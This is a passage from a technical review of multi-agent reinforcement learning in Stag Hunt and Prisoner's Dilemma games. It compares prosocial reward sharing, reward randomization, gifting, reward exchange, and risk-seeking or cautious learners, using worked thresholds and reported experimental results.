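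The rewards in the table show why a weight of one half is not enough. Suppose an agent is next to the stag and its partner will step onto the stag with probability q. Ignoring plants and later moves, a selfish agent gains by stepping on if

q ≥ penalty / (5 + penalty)

At α = 0.5, the required q is half as large, so with a penalty of 5 it falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But an untrained partner right beside the stag steps onto it only about one time in four, and a partner farther away cannot. Averaged over all the times the stag catches up with an agent, q is far below 0.25, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag.

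Two prosocial agents do better because each loses points when the stag gores the other, so each has a reason to come and help when the stag is chasing its partner. If only one agent is prosocial, it has a reason to help the selfish agent but gets no help when the stag is chasing it.

In Harvest, by contrast, random play often leads to the good outcome. An untrained agent sometimes walks onto a mature plant by accident, especially if plants spend most of their lives mature, and both agents then receive 2 points. A fully prosocial agent also takes almost no risk by waiting. It values a young plant at 0.5 and a mature plant at 2, whichever agent picks it, so it does no worse if its partner takes a young plant than if it takes the plant itself. The main risk is that the plant matures and dies before anyone picks it. Once one agent waits reliably, its selfish partner can earn 2 points instead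 of 1 by waiting too, and easily learns to do so.

In the two-action game, the only outcome that is not an equilibrium is one player hunting while the other forages. A Markov game has many more such outcomes, because every partly learned policy earns some reward, and those rewards influence early learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that in Harvest, changing how long plants stay young changes what a random policy earns but not the payoffs of either equilibrium.

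They also tried a version in which the stag runs away from the agents. The agents never learned to hunt it, because they hardly ever landed on it together while exploring. Leibo and colleagues had made a similar point about hunting in pairs in the game Wolfpack.

Later work separates this difficulty from the risk of hunting alone. Yasir, Howes and colleagues adapted the 5×5 game in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), building on an open-source version from Nesterov-Rappoport's *The Evolution of Trust* (2022). They trained pairs of selfish agents with PPO, a newer policy gradient method, and ended each episode once both agents had received a reward. A joint catch paid 25, a plant 2, and meeting the stag alone −1. In a two-action game, these payoffs would give a threshold p* of only 0.12, so agents should need little trust in each other to hunt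 the stag.

When the stag followed the nearer agent, pairs learned to hunt most of the time. When it moved at random, pairs in three of the four versions of the game learned almost only to forage, and longer training and a search for better settings did not help. Yet when Yasir and colleagues first trained agents in those three versions without any reward for plants and then restored it, the agents kept hunting and earned far more than foragers did.

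Hunting is risk-dominant in these versions by Yasir and colleagues' own measurements, although they describe foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium. When they paired trained hunters and foragers, the average payoffs implied thresholds between about 0.10 and 0.19. The agents foraged because they had not discovered how to hunt together.

Prosociality would probably not have solved this. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single controller to move both agents and maximize their combined reward. It had the same goal as two fully prosocial agents and didn't depend on a separate partner's cooperation, but it did no better in the same three versions.

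A stag that followed the agents went with success here, but with failure for the lone prosocial agent in the original game. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the payoffs differed. Here, a joint catch was worth 25 times the penalty for meeting the stag alone, so a few lucky catches could outweigh many bad encounters. In the original game, a joint catch was worth 5, and the researchers raised the penalty to make hunting riskier.

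### Noise from the partner's rewards

Sharing a partner's reward can also slow learning. Policy gradient methods estimate which of an agent's actions led to its rewards. If those actions barely affect the partner, the partner's gains and losses mostly add noise to this estimate. In the Markov Stag Hunt, for example, a prosocial agent receives half a point whenever its partner finds a plant, even if it did nothing to help.

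Suppose the two agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, and the agent's actions affect only its own reward. At α = 0.5, its actions have half as much effect on its total reward, but the random variation in that total falls by only about 30%. The agent then needs roughly twice as many episodes to learn which action is better with the same reliability. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that this noise may slow convergence in typical environments, though they did not measure the delay in their games.

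## Later tests, the costs of prosociality, and other routes to joint hunting

In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) revisited two of Peysakhovich and Lerer's gridworlds and concluded that sharing rewards is not enough to solve such games. Their method trains agents on many altered versions of a game and keeps the agents that perform best in the original.

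### Reward randomization and Monster-Hunt

Tang and colleagues began with the two-action game, played by two selfish policy gradient learners whose initial probabilities of hunting are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They proved an upper bound on how often such a pair ends up hunting together. The bound is (2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²), where ε is (h − c) / (m − g). Since p* equals 1 / (1 + ε), this equals 1 − p*², the chance that at least one agent starts above the threshold p*. If neither does, both drift towards foraging.

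With h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = −20, p* is 21/22 and the bound is 8.9%. The actual chance is much lower, because one agent above the threshold is rarely enough. If both agents follow the exact gradient at equal speed, they reach joint hunting only when the sum of their starting probabilities exceeds the sum of their thresholds, which happens 0.4% of the time here. Prosociality raises this chance to 19% when one agent has α = 0.5 and to 63% when both do.

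In reward randomization, the designer draws many reward functions at random, trains a pair of agents on each, tests every pair under the original rewards and keeps the best. That pair then trains further in the original game, in case its behavior is not an equilibrium there. This works because some of the altered games make hunting easy to learn. Tang and colleagues proved that a draw has at least a 0.4 probability of yielding joint hunting if its four payoffs are sampled uniformly from −1 to 1, however harsh the original game is. With ten draws, the probability that at least one succeeds is therefore more than 99%.

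Another test used a ten-round Stag Hunt that paid −50 for hunting alone. Selfish pairs always foraged and earned 20 points between them. A pair that had trained with a reward only for hunting together earned 74.8 of a possible 80 points under the original rewards.

Monster-Hunt, their version of the Markov Stag Hunt, keeps the 5×5 board and the chase. Catching the monster together earns each agent 5 points, meeting it alone loses an agent 2, and an apple earns 2. Reward randomization varied these three numbers between −5 and 5. Some of the most useful settings gave no points for apples and rewarded an agent for meeting the monster alone, so agents had no reason to learn to avoid it. After further training under the original rewards, the pairs met first, then approached the monster together. Yasir and colleagues' agents had likewise learned to hunt once plants were temporarily worthless.

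The shared-reward baseline, in which both agents received the sum of their rewards, earned clearly less than reward randomization in Monster-Hunt. Tang and colleagues plotted this comparison from three training runs but did not report the numbers. They did report numbers for a two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by eating smaller cells. Two agents catch prey faster together, but the larger one can also eat its partner. An agent loses points for losing mass in the standard version but not in the aggressive one.

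| Training method | Average reward, standard | Average reward, aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1.08 | 3.55 |
| Best of several selfish runs | 3.82 | 3.35 |
| Shared reward | 3.84 | 4.62 |
| Reward randomization with further training | 4.34 | 8.91 |

Sharing rewards helped in the standard version, though no more than running selfish training several times and keeping the best result. In the aggressive version, it led to an odd form of cooperation in which the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner until its partner ate it, because being eaten carried no penalty and earned points for both. The two almost never hunted together.

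Both agents shared rewards in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about a single prosocial agent. A designer who controls only one agent also cannot use reward randomization directly, because the method trains both agents.

### Gifts between selfish agents

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, object that prosocial rewards require someone with the power to make agents care about each other. They instead keep the agents selfish but let them give away some of their reward. Each agent chooses whether to hunt or forage and, at the same time, whether to give its partner a gift of a fixed size, 10 points in most experiments. The full amount is subtracted from the giver's reward and added to the partner's.

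In a one-shot game, giving is always worse than not giving, because the giver loses 10 points and the gift comes too late to influence the partner's choice. No agent gives at equilibrium, and the game's pure equilibria are otherwise unchanged. Gifts can therefore affect only how learning proceeds.

Wang and colleagues trained selfish agents with deep Q-networks, a neural-network form of Q-learning. They used h = 2 and m = c = 1, varied the payoff for hunting alone, and counted how many of 1,024 runs ended in joint hunting.

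| Payoff for hunting alone | Threshold p* | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (low risk) | 0.75 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 (medium risk) | 0.875 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 (high risk) | 0.917 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

They attribute the drop at low risk to the extra actions, which make exploration harder. The drop is about 1.8 standard errors, so it may also be partly due to chance.

They argue that early gifts produce the gains by reducing the risk of hunting. But an agent receives its partner's gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift does not change which action gives the higher reward. The reward the giver loses may matter more. In the policy gradient version of the game, which Wang and colleagues also analyzed, an agent quickly learns to stop giving and shifts towards the actions without a gift, most strongly towards the one it already favors. An agent that starts out leaning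 towards hunting therefore leans further that way before its losses from hunting alone can reverse the trend. If something similar happens in Q-learning, the outcome should depend mainly on whether both agents lean towards hunting at the start, which would be true of about one pair in four. The success rates with gifts are a little below that and barely change with risk.

The gains were smaller in groups. At medium risk, gifts raised joint hunting from 7.8% to 12.1% among three agents and from 5.1% to 7.4% among four.

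Wang and colleagues did not run prosocial agents for comparison. Hunting would be risk-dominant for a pair with α = 0.5 in all three two-player games, whereas about four in five pairs with gifting still foraged. Gifting has the advantage that agents need not observe each other's rewards, but it adds actions to the game for every player. Peysakhovich and Lerer's method changes one agent and does not change the game.

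### What a prosocial agent can lose

A prosocial agent does well in a Stag Hunt because its partner gains by joining it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the partner gains by taking advantage of it. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent with α = 0.5 values each outcome at the average of the two payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
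|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperating is better in both columns, so the agent always cooperates. Its selfish partner earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so the partner defects. The agent gets 0, while a selfish agent would have earned 1. The pair's total rises from 2 to 5, all of which goes to the partner.

A smaller weight α does not help much, because any α above 0.2 still makes the agent cooperate with a partner that always defects. Against such a partner, the agent values cooperating at 5α and defecting at (1 − α) + α = 1.

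Even in a Stag Hunt, a prosocial agent can earn less than a selfish one if its partner does not adapt. In the worked example (h = 2, m = c = 1, g = −2), suppose the partner hunts half the time whatever the agent does. A selfish agent forages and earns 1 per round. An agent with α = 0.5 hunts, because the partner's hunting probability of 0.5 is above its threshold of 0.375, and earns 0 on average. If the partner never hunts, the prosocial agent eventually stops hunting too, so its losses are temporary.

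They become permanent when α is high enough to make hunting dominant. In the game with h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, α = 0.5 is high enough. With a partner that never hunts, the agent then earns 0 per round instead of 1, while the partner earns 3. A partner that learned would start hunting to get 4, but one with a fixed policy would not.

An agent that can recognize its partner's behavior avoids some of these losses. Tang and colleagues trained one against a varied set of partners from their randomized games, without giving its policy the partner's identity. In Monster-Hunt, the agent averaged 20.9 joint catches per episode with an unfamiliar partner that tended to hunt jointly. With a partner that only ate apples, it averaged 2.7 joint catches and ate 13.6 apples. Recognition was less reliable in the ten-round Stag Hunt. The agent still hunted in 3.6 rounds on average with a partner that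 always foraged, with wide variation.

### Conditional cooperation and reward exchange

For social dilemmas, Peysakhovich and Lerer themselves turned to agents that cooperate conditionally. In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (2018), their agent cooperates while its average reward stays above a set level and defects when the reward falls below it, so it stops cooperating with a partner that exploits it. The agent does not need to observe its partner's actions, but its designer must train both a cooperative and a defecting policy in advance.

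Selfish learners do not necessarily win in the long run, even though prosocial learners can be exploited. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Instability of Selfish Learning in Repeated Games*, let learning rules compete on the long-run payoffs they produce. In most of the classic two-player games they studied, selection favored rules with some concern for the other player over purely selfish ones. Players in these repeated games can respond to each other, so the result gives little support for cooperating unconditionally.

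A binding agreement can also protect a cooperator. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose reward exchange, in which every agent commits in advance to keep a share s of its future rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. With two agents, each then receives s times its own reward plus 1 − s times its partner's. This is the formula for two prosocial agents with α = 1 − s, except that here the agents actually transfer rewards. Because its partner has made the same commitment, a cooperator receives part of what its partner earns.

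A game's self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains dominant. It is 3/4 for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. For the version above, with 5 in place of 4, it is 3/5, because an agent that keeps a share s gets 5s from defecting and 3 from cooperating when its partner cooperates. Willis and colleagues give 2/3 for their Stag Hunt.

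The measure does not apply to the harshest Stag Hunts. Willis and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if cooperating always raises the group's total. The worked example does not meet this condition, because one hunter and one forager earn −1 together, less than the 2 that two foragers earn. Even equal sharing (α = 0.5 for both agents) cannot make hunting dominant in that example.

The self-interest level is harder to find in Markov games, where cooperation is a matter of degree. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training selfish agents and then gradually reducing the share of their rewards they kept, until the group's performance matched its best under any amount of sharing. They ran this procedure five times in each of two seven-player games: Commons Harvest, where apples regrow only if the agents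 leave some unpicked, and Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river.

Agents could keep between 29% and 33% of their rewards in Commons Harvest and between 25% and 29% in Clean Up. At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent weighs its own reward two to two and a half times as heavily as any other agent's. Full sharing would leave each agent 14%. In Commons Harvest, the group's average reward rose from 295 to 540 when the share agents kept fell from 33% to 29%.

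In follow-up runs, agents that kept the estimated share of their rewards did better than agents that shared everything equally. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more of its own reward makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions earned reward. This fits Peysakhovich and Lerer's warning that other agents' rewards add noise to learning. The follow-up agents had never met other agents before, and they also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, when they kept slightly more than the estimated share. Agents therefore seem to need to share more to escape an established selfish equilibrium than to avoid one from the start. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested only agents that began untrained, so their results may understate how prosocial an agent must be when its partner is experienced.

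### Optimistic and cautious learners

Changing how an agent treats risk can also lower its threshold for hunting, without using the partner's reward. Early methods gave bad results less weight. Lenient learners ignore some low rewards because the partner may still have been exploring. Hysteretic learners adjust less after a bad result than after a good one. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) extends the idea to policy gradient methods by ignoring results that were worse than expected. The method beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the other six.

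Agents can also be too optimistic. In *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents that sought out high rewards did better in a one-step game. In longer games, constantly seeking the highest reward did not generally help, because agents also have to use what they have already learned.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives these methods a firmer basis by treating optimism as a preference for risk. A risk-averse agent acts as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are, and a risk-seeking agent does the reverse. One standard way to model a taste for risk is to rank actions by the average of e^reward instead of the average reward. In the worked example, an agent of this kind hunts if

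p·e² + (1 − p)·e⁻² ≥ e

which gives a threshold of 0.36. This is close to the 0.375 of an agent with α = 0.5. An equally risk-averse agent, which tries to minimize the average of e^(−reward), has a threshold of 0.97.

Risk-seeking and prosocial agents behave differently in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting always gives a higher payoff there, so no attitude to risk makes cooperating attractive. A risk-seeking agent therefore avoids the one-sided cooperation that lowers a prosocial agent's payoff, but risk-seeking cannot lead it to mutual cooperation either. In a Stag Hunt with a partner that hunts half the time regardless of what the agent does, the risk-seeking agent makes the same mistake as the prosocial agent and lowers its own payoff.

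Caution has some value when partners are unreliable. In the gridworld experiment in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, strongly risk-averse agents settled for hare. The experiment also tested what happened when a partner ignored its policy at random moments and took a fixed action, such as always moving in one direction. The hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But the test compared each agent with its own undisturbed return, which was about three times as high for the stag hunters, so they could lose more than half of it and still earn more than the hare hunters.

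Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, also show that aversion to risky rewards raises the threshold for hunting. They instead propose making learning more cautious. Their agent tracks how often its partner hunts and learns less from its own hunting when the partner is unpredictable. At the setting they favor, the reduction is at most 20%. The agent hunted more than 92% of the time against a noisy partner, compared with 63% to 75% for agents trained with PPO alone. The partner in this test drew its strategy at random and did not learn, so the experiment does not show whether two learning agents would keep hunting together.

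Ganguly and colleagues also state that prosocial agents stop cooperating under heavy partner noise, but their reported experiments include no prosocial agents. The threshold formula suggests that prosociality makes agents more tolerant of noise. In their illustrative Stag Hunt, which pays 5 for a joint hunt, 2 for hare and −5 for hunting alone, a selfish agent stops hunting when its partner hunts less than 70% of the time, while an agent with α = 0.5 stops only below 35%. In a mixed pair, noise is therefore more likely to drive the selfish partner back to foraging.
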